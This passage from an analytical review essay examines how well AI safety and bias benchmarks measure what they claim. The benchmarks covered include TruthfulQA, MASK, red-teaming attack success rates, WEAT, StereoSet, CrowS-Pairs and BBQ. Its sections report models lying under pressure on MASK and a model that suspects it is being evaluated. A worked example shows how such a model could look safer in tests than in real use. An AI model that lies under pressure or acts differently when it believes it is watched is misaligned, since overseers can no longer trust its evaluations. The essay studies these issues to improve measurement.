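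The reply has a drawback, because somebody must choose the norms. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research survey, points out that choosing an ethical theory or a set of values for a system is itself a value-laden decision. Critics can see and dispute that decision when the code is stated. ETHICS has no such code, and its norms are implicit in the crowdworkers' answers and in the removal of contested cases.

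### From truthfulness to honesty

Truth seems easier to benchmark than ethics because many questions have answers that people can check. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. One is about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up the same misconceptions.

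Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that always answered "No comment" would therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness, so they also measured how informative the answers were. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person who took the test scored 94% and 87%.

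Lin and colleagues stated that a model that scored well might still be untruthful in a specialised field, a news article or a long conversation. They also cited earlier work that distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A person who sincerely repeats a myth is honest but not truthful, and a liar can say something true by accident. Measuring honesty requires knowing what the speaker believes, and Lin and colleagues noted that it would be hard to establish what a language model "knows".

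This difficulty helps explain why truthfulness came to stand in for honesty. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted their models to be honest but measured truthfulness instead, partly with TruthfulQA, because they could not infer what a model believed. They acknowledged that truthfulness was a proxy, but according to *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), many benchmarks presented as tests of honesty actually measure accuracy, the correctness of a model's beliefs.

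MASK separates accuracy from honesty by asking about the same fact more than once. The researchers first ask a model a neutral question and treat the answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to answer differently. Comparing the neutral answer with the facts measures accuracy, while comparing it with the answer under pressure measures honesty. The table applies this to whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which it does not.

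| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Is the answer under pressure true? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |

If a test scores only whether the final answer is true, a model that held a misconception but denied it under pressure would get full marks. A model that lied would also get the same score as one that was sincerely wrong.

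Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest. Most leading models scored well on truthfulness benchmarks, yet many lied under pressure. This divergence is evidence of discriminant validity. A developer who cited a truthfulness score as proof of honesty would therefore often have been wrong.

MASK uses the neutral answer as a proxy for belief, so a model that misled the researchers in the same way both times would look honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as a benchmark that measures honesty, but the six categories it lists do not all clearly test honesty. One tests whether a model invents statistics, which is a matter of honesty. Another tests whether it will write disinformation on request, which may be harmful but does not necessarily deceive the person who asked. Averaging over the categories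 could therefore combine lying and obedience in one score.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

If ETHICS and TruthfulQA partly measure what a model knows, more capable models should score better on them. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). The group included Hendrycks, who had led the work on ETHICS. They collected dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the capability score.

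Scores on both ETHICS and TruthfulQA had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, so capability accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance in the scores. Some other safety benchmarks had much weaker correlations with capability, and on a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models appeared less safe because they knew more. The group used the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

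The result for ETHICS is not surprising. Its abstract states that models must connect knowledge of the physical and social world to value judgments, and Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin found prompts that required only the physical knowledge. The score therefore combines the concept being measured with an unrelated ability.

TruthfulQA is more striking because the relationship was once reversed. In 2021 larger models were generally less truthful, and the largest model in one family did 17% worse than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues expected this, since a larger model learns human misconceptions more thoroughly. By 2024 the more capable models were doing better on the same questions, though capability is not the same as size. Developers had by then begun to train models on human feedback as well as web text. The questions and answers had also been public for years, so some models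 may have seen them in training, in which case a high score would partly reflect memorization.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability may still measure safety. More capable models may really repeat fewer myths, which would benefit their users. But the correlation makes a higher score poor evidence that any particular safety work succeeded. If a developer releases a larger model with new safety training and it scores higher on TruthfulQA, the increase in size might explain the whole gain. To isolate the effect of the training, researchers would have to compare the model with others of similar capability. The correlation also depends on which models researchers include, and it would probably be lower among models of about equal capability.

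### When attack success rates are comparable

Researchers also assess safety by red teaming, in which people or other models try to make a system misbehave. Red teaming began mainly as a way to find and describe weaknesses. Increasingly, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that led to undesirable behaviour, and use it to claim that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often does not support such claims.

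Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Doctors use these results mainly to predict how future patients will do, so each percentage is an estimate for a larger population. If the first figure measures survival after two years and the second after three, they estimate different quantities, and a larger trial would not make them comparable. This mistake would be obvious in a medical study, but the paper finds similar ones in well-cited studies of AI systems.

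They consider a comparison meaningful when two conditions hold. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its quantity.

Studies can fail the condition of coherence by counting success differently. Some make one attempt per harmful request, while others make many and count the request as a success if any attempt works. The average for single attempts can't be converted into a rate for many attempts without knowing how successes are distributed across requests. For example, two systems might each misbehave in 10% of single attempts. If one request in ten always succeeds on the first system and the others never do, its rate after 20 attempts per request is still 10%. If every request to the second system has an independent 10% chance of succeeding each time, its rate after 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰,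 or about 88%.

The validity condition concerns the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. What matters is whether the behaviour was really undesirable, and the judge only approximates this. If *r* is the true rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate is

R = tr + f(1 − r)

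Suppose two systems both have a true success rate of 20%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes in each. It wrongly counts 5% of the first system's harmless answers as successes, but 25% of the second's, perhaps because the second system discusses the request at length before declining. The reported rates are then 22% and 38%. A larger sample would make researchers more confident in this false difference.

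An accurate judge still needs a sensible definition. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise and easy to apply, but it has nothing to do with safety. Most studies of this kind use a much more reasonable definition, which treats safety as refusing harmful requests. Even so, a system that refused every request would count as perfectly safe, just as a model that always answered "No comment" would count as perfectly truthful. Chouldechova and colleagues do not estimate what share of published comparisons are faulty. A team can still learn which of two systems refuses more reliably if it tests them with the same requests, the same number of attempts and a judge checked on both.

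### Models that suspect a test

Even a careful comparison assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives a reason to doubt this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

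A model's score could improve only because it recognises more of the test cases as tests. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 20% of the test cases, its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%. If a later model has the same two rates but suspects 96% of the test cases, its measured rate is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 1.4%. The later model's measured rate is more than 80% lower, although both models would behave equally badly in situations they took to be real.

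The 96% figure does not show that this happened. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, and it may also suspect one during ordinary use. Researchers could compare its behaviour with and without suspicion, but only 4% of cases are without it. Those cases are probably also unusual, since something about them made them look less like a test.

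## Surveys of how papers define bias and which datasets they reuse

Literature surveys show how common a practice is better than case histories do, because reviewers choose papers by a fixed rule and count what they find. But most surveys describe a field at a single time, so they don't show a measure replacing a concept over time.

### Motives and techniques in research on language technology

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" and "fairness", dropped papers that used those words in unrelated senses, and followed citations to find papers the search had missed. They sorted each paper twice, by the harm that motivated it and by the harm its technique measured or reduced.

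Their scheme separates allocational harms, in which a system distributes loans, jobs or other opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, in which it stereotypes, demeans or ignores a group. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
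| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

At least 26 of the 30 papers that mentioned unfair allocation therefore had no technique for measuring or reducing it. The mismatch was especially common in work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. A researcher might show that names common among African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than other names do, and justify the work by warning that a résumé filter built on the embeddings could discriminate, without testing one. This resembles the renaming stage of substitution, in which people draw conclusions that a score cannot support. But it is weaker evidence of substitution than a false conclusion would be, because researchers often open a paper with a problem much larger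 than the one they study.

Blodgett and colleagues also found no apparent ethical concern behind 32% of the papers, many of which treated bias as a problem of system performance. The papers used the word "bias" in different ways, which suggests that the researchers did not share an unstated understanding of it, though they may have thought it too obvious to explain why bias is wrong. Some used "racial bias" for the distances between names and unpleasant words. Others used it for toxicity classifiers that give higher scores to tweets in African American English, which is a bias against the people who write the tweets. Even papers on the same task, such as machine translation, often had different conceptions of bias.

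This variety is also evidence against the simplest form of substitution, in which one measure defines a word for a whole field. It is more consistent with many small substitutions, in which each team's measure determines what "bias" means in one paper. One exception is a well-known test of word embeddings that adapts the Implicit Association Test from social psychology, so its users can draw on existing research about what that test measures.

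Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They also recommended drawing on research about language and social hierarchy, and working with the communities that the systems affect.

### Whether the call for definitions changed practice

Five years later, Ghosh and Wilson reported in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (2025) that most researchers still did not define bias. They searched four large conferences and publishers for work since 2014 that combined a term for AI or language models with "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". For two of the four, they kept only the first 250 search results. They screened 727 abstracts by hand, kept 189 papers, and recorded whether and how each defined bias.

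| How the paper explained "bias" | Papers |
|---|---|
| A definition in words | 34 |
| Examples only | 61 |
| A formula or other technical criterion only | 94 |

Ghosh and Wilson count the 155 papers (82%) in the last two rows as having no working definition. But the two rows are different kinds of evidence. One paper in the second row gives the example of a translation system that assumes a doctor is a man. Someone who gives this example has an idea of bias apart from any score, and may reasonably expect readers to share it. Papers in the third row come closer to substituting a measure for the concept. One defines gender bias in a set of retrieved images as the scaled difference between the numbers of images of each gender, so readers have only the formula to go by. The researchers may still have had a broader idea in mind, but we cannot tell from a count of definitions what they would have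 done if the formula had given an answer they thought was wrong.

Ghosh and Wilson also found that gender bias often stood in for other kinds of bias. Of the 189 papers, 151 examined gender bias, and 58 examined nothing else. The most common explanation for this focus was that large datasets with gender labels already existed. Some researchers used gender as an example or proxy and suggested that their methods would also work for other biases. Most of the papers that treated gender as binary acknowledged this as a limitation (114 of 138).

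The two surveys define bias differently. Blodgett and colleagues hold that calling a system biased means judging its behaviour harmful. Ghosh and Wilson treat bias as a slant that may be harmless or even useful, as when a program offers flu vaccines to older people first, and they want researchers to define harm separately. The two teams might therefore not accept the same sentence as an adequate definition of bias.

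The evidence of change over time is the weakest part of Ghosh and Wilson's review, and at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The abstract states that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition appeared in the previous five years, after the call for definitions. The introduction gives 74 out of 136, in the same sentence as the figure of 155. The body contains no count by year and gives 94 as the number of papers with only a technical definition.

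Even if 94 is correct, it does not show whether practice improved, because the paper does not give the total number of recent papers. The other 61 papers without a definition would be older, but the 34 with a definition could come from either period. The share without a definition would have fallen from 100% (61 of 61) to 73% (94 of 128) if all 34 were recent, or risen from 64% (61 of 95) to 100% (94 of 94) if all 34 were older.

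The 2020 survey doesn't provide the missing baseline, because Blodgett and colleagues counted vague motives and mismatched techniques but not papers that left bias undefined. Their paper had more than 1,400 citations when Ghosh and Wilson wrote, yet only three of the 189 papers defined bias with explicit reference to its advice. Others could have followed the advice without mentioning it. To find out whether the advice changed how papers define bias, someone would have to apply the same search and coding rule to papers from before and after 2020 and report the totals for each year. Another team could start with the list of papers that Ghosh and Wilson have published.

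### What researchers define and claim when they introduce a benchmark

Definitions were much more common in the language model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Nearly four in five had one. But a researcher who introduces a test has to explain what it is for, and the reviewers asked a different question, whether the paper explicitly defined the ability or application it was testing. The size of the gap therefore doesn't measure a difference in care between people who build benchmarks and people who study bias.

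Bean and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 for language model benchmarks, which left 2,189 papers. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, and the expert reviewers chose the final 445. Bean and colleagues also report on how well researchers could check a benchmark's scores.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reused data from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
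| Compared results with another benchmark for something similar | 35.2% |
| Chose at least some test items because they were easy to obtain | 27.0% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |

The figure for reuse is uncertain because the paper's recommendations put the share of benchmarks that reused earlier benchmarks or human exams at 38.2%. Reuse can carry a fault into tests with new names, although only 7.7% of the benchmarks took all their items from another benchmark. The lack of statistical tests makes it easy to read too much into small differences in scores. For example, a score of 80% on 500 independent questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a model that scores 82% may be no better.

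A result in the paper's appendix is evidence against widespread substitution of measures for concepts. Reviewers judged that the claims were consistent with the scope of the stated definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. The benchmark was meant to cover only part of what the definition described in 253 cases, and all of it in 196. Most researchers who introduced a benchmark seem to have kept their claims within their own definition, though a definition can be so broad or vague that few claims would fall outside it.

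But these are all founding papers. With Perspective and the four-fifths rule, other people left out the caveats when they adopted the measure, so a survey would have to cover later users too.

### How often researchers use the same few datasets

Counts of dataset use include researchers who reuse existing datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* examined 558 articles on fairness published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven conferences and several workshops. The articles used 226 datasets, more than 100 of them only once. The Adult income data appeared in 118 articles, the COMPAS criminal records in 81, and German Credit, a set of 1,000 credit records, in 35.

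Later surveys found the same three datasets among the most used. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) lists the datasets researchers used to test methods for reducing bias. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) counted each use of a dataset in 142 papers from the earlier survey's period, then drew a smaller sample from two conferences in 2023. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) reviewed 95 software engineering studies, updating their search in September 2025.

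| Survey | What it counts | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* | 558 articles, 2014 to mid-2021 | 118 | 81 | 35 |
| Simson and colleagues, main sample | 280 dataset uses, 2014 to mid-2021 | 84 | 69 | 26 |
| *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* | Methods, up to 2023 | 32 | 9 | 15 |
| Simson and colleagues, later sample | 64 dataset uses, 2023 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
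| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | 95 studies, up to September 2025 | 48 | 30 | 37 |

Adult appears in 21% of the articles in the first row and 51% of the studies in the last, but this difference is not evidence of growth, because the surveys cover different fields and the last one includes older studies as well as new ones. Nepomuceno and Petrillo's figures do show that the old datasets are still central to software engineering research on fairness. Thirteen of the studies they surveyed also used the "disparate impact" metric.

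Simson and colleagues' two samples allow a rough comparison over time. From the main sample to the later one, Adult's share of dataset uses fell from 30.0% to 20.3%, and COMPAS's share fell from 24.6% to 12.5%. By the significance test that applies to hiring rates, the fall for Adult could be due to chance (*z* is about 1.6), while the fall for COMPAS just passes the usual threshold (*z* is about 2.1). However, only the main sample is restricted to tabular data and one type of prediction task, and this difference alone would tend to make both shares smaller in the later sample.

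In 2021, Ding and colleagues published Folktables, a group of datasets meant to replace Adult. Researchers used Folktables 10 times in the 2023 sample and Adult 13 times. They had adopted Folktables quickly, but it had not displaced Adult. Together the two accounted for 36% of uses, more than Adult alone had in the earlier sample, so dependence on American census data may not have fallen.

The German Credit dataset provides more direct evidence that researchers can lose sight of what a dataset contains. Many have used it to test for sex discrimination, but Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that users cannot reliably recover a borrower's sex from the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex anyway, and 10 of the 22 papers on German Credit in Simson and colleagues' sample reported extracting it. A fairness score from such an experiment does not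 measure fairness between men and women, even if it is labeled that way. The researchers most likely had not seen Grömping's report and copied a common practice, an error they could make without a mistaken theory of fairness.

### Whether research is concentrating on fewer datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured a trend directly, though for machine learning as a whole. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and the datasets they use, and analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task and year from 2015 to 2020 they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If researchers use *n* datasets, the *i*-th of them *x*ᵢ times, and the average number of uses is *x̄*, the coefficient is

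G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

which Koch and colleagues multiply by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one. For example, four datasets with 25, 5, 5 and 5 uses have a corrected coefficient of 0.5, and four with 28, 4, 4 and 4 uses have one of 0.6.

The median task had a coefficient of 0.60 in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, slightly more than the difference between the two examples. The rise was smaller for language tasks and did not appear in every statistical model. Language tasks are the closest to research on bias in language models, so the general trend is poor evidence about that field. The data also end before chatbots became popular.

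Many researchers also tested their systems on data made for another purpose. In half of the task communities, at least 57.8% of the papers that used a dataset took one from a different task. The corresponding figure in language research was only 27.4%. Borrowing can be reasonable, since people can add new labels to old data, but it makes it more likely that a dataset's name won't match its original purpose.

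Uneven use of datasets is normal in AI research. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 10% of language datasets in the same catalogue appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. Some concentration is also useful, because researchers have to study a benchmark repeatedly to learn whether it is any good. A high count shows how much depends on a dataset's validity, but not whether its users have confused it with the thing they care about.

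### Different measures under one dataset's name

Such counts can also hide differences in how papers use the same dataset. Simson and colleagues could work out how 59 of the 69 COMPAS papers in their main sample had handled race. Those 59 papers prepared the data in eight different ways. Of these, 53 reduced the dataset's six racial categories to two by merging or deleting groups, and only one kept all six. Most of the papers therefore assessed racial fairness by comparing two groups, which were not always the same two.

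Simson and colleagues tested how much such choices matter using Bank Marketing, a dataset about a Portuguese bank's sales calls. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways, which differed in the version of the data, the protected characteristic (age, job or marital status) and how they divided people into groups. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven prepared datasets and ranked the models by predictive performance and by fairness. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the share of actual customers that a model identified.

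Model rankings by performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but rankings by fairness had an average correlation of only 0.04. Knowing which model was fairest on one version therefore barely helped predict which would be fairest on another. Rankings by a different metric, which compares how often a model predicts a sale in each group, were more stable. Two teams could apply the same fairness formula to Bank Marketing and still recommend different models because they had divided the customers differently.

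## Tests of whether bias benchmarks track bias

Researchers can also compare how models rank on different bias benchmarks to find out whether the benchmarks measure the same thing. If they do, a model that looks fair on one benchmark should usually look fair on the others, and should treat people fairly when it makes decisions. Most comparisons have found much weaker agreement, probably in part because researchers counted different things as bias each time they built a new kind of test.

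### Word associations

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures bias as an association between words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, based it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. People are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. WEAT replaces reaction times with distances between word embeddings.

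The test uses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. For each target word *w*, it calculates

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher for words that appear in similar contexts. The final score, called the effect size, is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

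In an example with invented numbers, *X* is John and Paul, *Y* is Amy and Joan, *A* is a list of career words and *B* is a list of family words. John's average similarity is 0.30 to the career words and 0.20 to the family words, so his *s* is 0.10. Paul's *s* is 0.06, Amy's is −0.04 and Joan's is −0.08. The men's average is 0.08 and the women's is −0.06, a gap of 0.14. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the four values, about 0.073, gives a *d* of about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. With eight names of each gender, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81.

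The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, whatever the size of the gap. If every value of *s* in the example were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.9. A researcher who shrank all the associations in an embedding by the same factor would therefore see no improvement in the score.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used "bias" for any regularity that a program learns from language, including harmless ones such as a preference for flowers, and "prejudice" for the harmful ones. Their main claim was about text. With a related test, they found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women and the percentage of women in those jobs, so the embeddings contained accurate facts about society as well as prejudices. They warned that their effect sizes do not mean the same as those in psychology, because the "subjects" are words instead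 of people.

Other researchers then began to use WEAT to judge whether they had made an embedding less biased. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or a version of it for sentences. The paper describes how a test that began as an "indicator" of bias became a "predictor" of it, "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". This is also close to the renaming stage of substitution.

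Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether reducing bias in embeddings also reduces it in applications, which no study they knew of had confirmed. They trained embeddings, made them more or less biased, and built each version into a system that either identified which person a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They then compared the embeddings' WEAT scores with the gaps between groups in each system's precision and recall.

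Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no correlation that held in every setting. The clearest correlation was in the pronoun task, which uses the same kind of career words as WEAT. It was moderate and positive for embeddings made with word2vec but absent for those made with fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT and the gap in recall rose and fell together when the researchers altered finished embeddings, but moved in opposite directions when they altered the training text. A team that tried only one of these methods could have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

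In Spanish, the words for science, geometry, sculpture and novel are all grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings. Scores from a literal translation of the English WEAT could therefore reflect grammar rather than gender bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rewrite the word lists before using them.

Later studies suggest that internal measures do track bias in applications, but only under narrow conditions. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison using words taken from the application tests, so that both measures concern the same bias. WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with bias in the pronoun task, but little or none with bias in hate speech detection. The pronoun system still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1 when it used an embedding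 with a WEAT score of zero. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a different internal measure correlated strongly with bias in applications, but the correlation disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the researchers calculated the two on different datasets. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that, across five language models, a variant of WEAT closely tracked bias in an application but some other measures did not. An internal measure can apparently predict bias in an application if the two share words and data, but this is little help to someone who wants a single score for bias in general.

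### Pairs of sentences

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both from 2020, test language models by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences. In StereoSet, the two sentences usually describe the same group differently, for example by calling a mother "caring" or "mean". CrowS-Pairs instead makes the same statement about two groups, one disadvantaged and one advantaged. Both benchmarks measure the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability, and an ideal model would score 50%.

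*StereoSet* (2020) came with a public leaderboard "to track the bias of future language models". Its main score also rewards general language ability, so a model could rise on the leaderboard partly by getting better at predicting text. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) presents its data as substantially more reliable than StereoSet's, because crowdworkers validated 80% of a sample of its examples and 62% of a sample from StereoSet.

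A year later, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined the items themselves and found far more faults. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* takes its title from a StereoSet item labelled as a test of racial stereotypes. The item begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" (misspelled in the original), and the model has to choose between two continuations about an exchange student who is a star of either the art shows or the football team. Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, the first sentence is about a fish, and neither continuation has anything to do with Norway.

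Other items had different faults. One CrowS-Pairs item varies whether a bettor expected a Scottish or an American horse to win, which has no obvious connection to anyone's disadvantage. Another describes a man as either "poor" or "rich" and as therefore having very little money, so a model that understands the sentence should prefer "poor". In a third, a construction worker's wheelbarrow or wheelchair is stuck in gravel, and a model would favour the wheelbarrow whatever it had learned about disability.

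Blodgett and colleagues labelled all 120 items in Winogender and a random sample of 100 from each of the other datasets. Winogender and WinoBias test whether a system links pronouns to occupations according to gender stereotypes. The first percentage in the table is the share of items with none of the faults on the researchers' list. The second also includes items whose only faults were basic, such as spelling mistakes or differences in sentence length.

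| Benchmark | Number of pairs | No faults | No faults or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

The figures are estimates, so if 3 items in a sample of 100 are sound, the true share could be about 1% to 9%. The standard was also strict, since an item with a typing error can still contain a real stereotype. But the last column shows that most items in both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs would still have failed with their spelling corrected.

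Faulty items can hide bias as well as exaggerate it. Suppose that 3% of the pairs are sound and that a model picks the "stereotypical" sentence in half of the rest. If it picked the stereotype in every sound pair, it would score 0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 50% = 51.5%, which looks almost unbiased. In practice, bias would raise the score more than this, because some of the faulty pairs also carry stereotypes, but a score near 50% is still weak evidence that a model is free of bias.

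Even with better items, there would still be a problem with what the benchmarks compare. The belief that mothers are more caring than fathers is harmful because it pushes women towards unpaid work. StereoSet can't detect this belief because it compares a caring mother with a mean one. The target of 50% is also hard to justify for statements so demeaning that a model should give them a low probability for any group. Blodgett and colleagues objected that the benchmarks lacked a clearly stated definition of stereotyping, though they did not insist on one correct definition.

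*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) compares StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs after cleaning up both along the lines Blodgett and colleagues suggested. Abdullah X's *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites it for the view that each stereotype dataset captures only part of a broader concept.

### Associations and decisions in current models

The embedding studies and the item audit are now mainly of historical interest because they concern older systems and benchmarks. Abdullah X tested the same assumption, that biased associations lead to biased decisions, on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The test used Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. To measure associations, Abdullah X gave each model a surname and had it divide 100 points among possible universities or types of school, ranked by status. To measure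 decisions, Abdullah X had the models score applicants whose records were identical except for the name. The applicants were seeking university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and the largest difference was 62 points. All eight gave elite surnames more points than equally unfamiliar rare surnames, so rarity alone could not explain the association. But in five models, the effect of an elite surname on decisions was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, a range Abdullah X had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The other three gave imprecise or borderline results, with no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with high status most strongly but showed almost no bias in its decisions.

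Models with stronger associations did not reliably make more biased decisions (*r* = 0.201). However, with eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the decisions showed little bias for the associations to predict. The more informative result is that a model can strongly associate a name with status and still ignore the name when it has better evidence. This may not be true of other names or tasks, and Abdullah X cites studies in which changing an applicant's name did change models' hiring recommendations.

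The measured association also depended on whether a model could decline to answer. When Abdullah X let the models reply that a surname was not enough to judge by, four of the eight always gave that reply. These four would show an association on a benchmark that forces an answer but none on one that allows them to abstain.

### From preferences to answers in BBQ

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) scores models on their answers instead of comparing probabilities. Parrish and colleagues (2021) built its 58,492 multiple-choice examples from templates they wrote themselves. Each template uses a bias documented in an earlier source, so crowdworkers didn't have to guess what counts as a stereotype. Some questions come with too little information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Others come with a passage that supplies the answer. Parrish and colleagues count a model as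 biased if a stereotype makes it reject a valid answer.

| Test | What counts as bias | What an unbiased system would do |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT | A difference in how close two sets of words are to two sets of attributes | Show no difference |
| StereoSet | Giving a higher probability to a stereotypical description of a group | Favour the stereotype in half the pairs |
| CrowS-Pairs | Giving a stereotypical statement a higher probability when it is about a disadvantaged group | Favour the stereotype in half the pairs |
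| BBQ | Choosing a stereotypical answer over a valid one | Answer from the evidence, or say "unknown" |

BBQ has an accuracy score and a bias score for each kind of question, as *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) explains. If *n* is the number of answers other than "unknown" and *b* is the number of those that match the stereotype, the bias score for questions with enough information is

s = 2b/n − 1

BBQ's bias score, *s*, is 1 if all answers other than "unknown" follow the stereotype, 0 if half do and −1 if none do, though researchers often multiply it by 100. For questions that don't give enough information to answer, BBQ also multiplies *s* by the share of wrong answers, so a model that rarely guesses gets a score near zero.

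Accuracy and bias can rank models in opposite orders. The invented figures below are for 100 questions that lack enough information.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Says "unknown" | 80 | 60 |
| Follows the stereotype | 20 | 20 |
| Goes against the stereotype | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Bias score | 0.2 | 0 |

Model A is more accurate, but all of its mistakes follow the stereotype. Model B makes twice as many mistakes, but they don't favor either group. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would conclude that A was less biased.

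Some researchers report only accuracy. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce bias in language models, uses BBQ's two accuracy scores and describes the benchmark as a test of "social bias and robust reasoning". If BBQ also tests reasoning, a higher accuracy score does not necessarily mean less bias.

The original BBQ also covers only social biases relevant to the United States. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) repeats this caution and describes versions for other countries, including Korea, China and India. The Korean team found that a machine translation of BBQ measured bias differently from a version adapted to Korean society, so a BBQ score can mean something different after translation.

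### How Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks

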